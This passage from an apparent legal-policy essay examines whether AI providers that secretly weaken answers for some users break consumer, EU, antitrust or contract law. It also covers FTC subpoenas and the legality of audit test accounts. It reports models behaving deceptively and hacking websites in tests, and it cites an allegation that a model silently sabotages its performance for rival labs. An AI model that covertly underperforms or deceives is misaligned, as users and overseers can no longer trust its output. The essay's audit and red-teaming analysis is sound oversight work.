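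Their objection is much weaker against a hidden safeguard. When a provider adds a steering vector for only some requests, the same model without the vector is the unaltered version. The FTC could ask whether the provider made its own product worse for some customers and let them think otherwise, without having to decide what is true about history or race. A court might still treat the weakened answer as protected speech, but no court is known to have considered the question.

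### The 2026 subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses before deciding whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concern potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

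The FTC's demands may well include hidden safeguards, but none of this coverage mentions them and there is no public sign that the agency is pursuing them. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and "safeguarding practices" most naturally means what the companies did to prevent such incidents. But a request for documents about safeguards could easily include a safeguard that Anthropic concealed from users, and the agency could compare those documents with the marketing material it also requested. Curi notes that the FTC's powers also extend to how companies charge and whether they mislead users.

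The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), an agency spokesperson says that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

### Europe's duty to give reasons

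EU law comes closer to requiring request-level notice. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts them because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. The duty covers hiding or demoting a post, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user allegedly broke, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal. The user must receive it by the time the restriction takes effect.

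Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, used Article 17 against X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023 he shared a news article about a proposed EU law on child abuse material, and X's automated moderation linked the post to child sexual exploitation. X then made his account harder to find without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. Mekić filed a small claim on 24 October. X told him in November that automated systems had restricted his account, but it did not identify the post until 12 January, eleven weeks after he filed. By then it had reviewed the case and lifted the restriction.

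Mekić won in July 2024. According to the Amsterdam district court's summary (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), X violated Article 17 and also Article 12, which entitles users to a working point of contact. The court also found that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber, and that one of the terms X relied on was unfair. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as the first known ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first known award of damages under the Act.

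The contract finding may matter more for AI than the Article 17 finding, because it doesn't depend on what kind of service X is. Mekić had paid for a service and X had secretly given him less. A broadly written term in X's contract did not excuse this, which is a warning for any provider that relies on its terms to justify secret degradation. But a Dutch small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

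### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Digital Services Act has no category for AI models, and Article 17 applies only to hosting services, which store information for their users. A chat app stores Ines's conversations and files, so a lawyer could argue that the app is a hosting service. The provider would answer that she pays for the text the model writes, and that storage is incidental. Features that let users publish, such as shared conversations or a shop for custom chatbots, look much more like hosting, while an API that returns an answer to a customer's software looks less like hosting.

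Some AI services fall under other parts of the Act. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and the strictest rules apply to search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT's search feature passed that number in 2025. But those rules are mostly about assessing risks to society, and Article 17 doesn't cover a service just because it is a search engine.

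If Article 17 did apply, Ines would still have to show that a weakened answer is one of the restrictions it lists. The nearest is "suspending part of the service", and the provider would point out that she got an answer. The article also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam, but that exemption would not cover a single doctoral student. Legislators evidently accepted that a provider need not give reasons to a network of false accounts, and defenders of secrecy make a similar argument about distillers.

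The EU's AI Act adds little for her. It requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and requires developers of general-purpose models to describe the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. A developer that did not tell those companies about a hidden safeguard might have given them an incomplete description. The European Commission can also demand access to such a model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. But the AI Act has no counterpart to Article 17, so if Commission inspectors found a rule for weakening answers, it would not necessarily be a violation.

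A less famous European law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, might help more. It requires a digital service to perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect. The seller can fall short of that standard only if it specifically informed the customer, who "expressly and separately" accepted the difference. For a subscription, the seller also has the burden of proving that the service met the standard. Ines would then not have to prove that it fell short, which takes an outside auditor hundreds of tasks. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it might cover her own subscription but not her university's.

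The other is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people in the EU ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. A flag on Ines's account would probably count as personal data, and a log entry tied to one of her requests might too. A provider could object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers, but it would have to justify the objection. Mekić also used the GDPR against X. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Amsterdam court later upheld penalty payments because X had not met its obligations under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

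### Harming rivals and refusing to help them

*Fable 5 Considered Harmful* (mkotlikov) claims that the model will "silently sabotage its own performance" when a request might compete with Anthropic. In legal terms, the allegation is that a leading provider sells a tool its rivals need, then makes it worse for them so that they fall behind. Other critics have also accused Anthropic of monopolistic conduct.

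In the United States, a monopolisation claim would probably fail because the law applies only to companies that have monopoly power or are dangerously close to it. A laboratory that dislikes Claude can buy from OpenAI or Google, or download an open model. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a ban on building competing systems is standard across the industry. If every leading provider enforced such a ban, rivals would have fewer alternatives, but companies don't break the law by independently choosing the same terms.

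Even a monopolist can usually decline to help its competitors. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), a customer alleged that Verizon had filled rival phone companies' orders poorly to keep people from switching to them. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate antitrust law. It contrasted the case with Aspen Skiing (1985), in which it had upheld liability against the owner of three ski mountains for ending a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. A provider that had never offered rivals its newest model for frontier research would look more like Verizon.

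If an AI provider ever acquires monopoly power, its right to refuse rivals might be a much better defence for blocking them openly than for doing so secretly. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in several ways, including by deceiving software developers. Microsoft had let them believe that programs written with its Java tools would run on any operating system, when they would run properly only on Windows. The developers could have chosen other tools if they had known. A secretly weakened answer could likewise keep a laboratory from switching to another model.

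European law is somewhat stricter, though it too applies only to dominant companies. It forbids them to put trading partners at a disadvantage by treating equivalent transactions differently. The FTC has shown some interest in competition among AI companies. In 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three others to explain their investments and partnerships, and warned against tactics that shut out competitors. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has since accused AI firms of seeking a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). None of this concerned the quality of answers that rivals receive.

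### Government customers

A government can protect itself with a contract that requires a fixed version of the model, advance notice of every change and a right to inspect the system. Ines, who pays $20 a month, would struggle to negotiate any of these terms.

The US government also has a stronger remedy against suppliers that cheat, the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly bills the government for something materially different from what it agreed to supply can owe three times the government's losses, and employees who report the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. No one is known to have applied the Act to covertly weakened AI answers, but billing an agency for one model while serving it a cheaper one would be a fairly ordinary case.

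The best-known dispute between a government and an AI provider began over contract terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US defence department full access to Claude because it objected to contract language that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limits how military agencies and contractors can use its products. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June that the defence secretary had rejected Anthropic's petition to change the label and that the court fight was unresolved. Whichever side is right about the contract, any military that depends on a model its supplier controls has an interest in knowing whether the supplier can alter it unnoticed.

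### Can auditors open test accounts?

Outsiders need evidence to enforce any of these laws. Collecting it through a paired-account audit may require them to break a provider's terms by automating a chat app or opening several accounts under invented identities.

In the United States, breaking a provider's terms of service to audit it is probably not a crime in itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination, much as an auditor would test an AI provider. The judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms of service would not violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over terms violations alone, such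 as creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites.

The risk grows if an auditor continues through new accounts after the provider tells them to stop, because a court may then decide that their authorisation has ended. Forging a student card would be a separate problem under laws unrelated to computers.

The provider can also sue for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn, had early success arguing that this was not hacking, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts. A provider would look bad if it sued a university team over a few hundred test questions, and closing the team's accounts would be cheaper.

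*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a remedy for both problems. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. They would also promise not to ban these researchers' accounts, with independent review of disputed cases. The proposal is mainly about testing models for dangerous behaviour, but its reasoning applies equally to testing for unequal treatment.

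If researchers auditing for unequal treatment must register their accounts with the provider to get protection, the provider will know which accounts to treat well. A university or another outside body could keep the list of accounts instead, and reveal an account to the provider only after the provider has banned it or the audit has ended.
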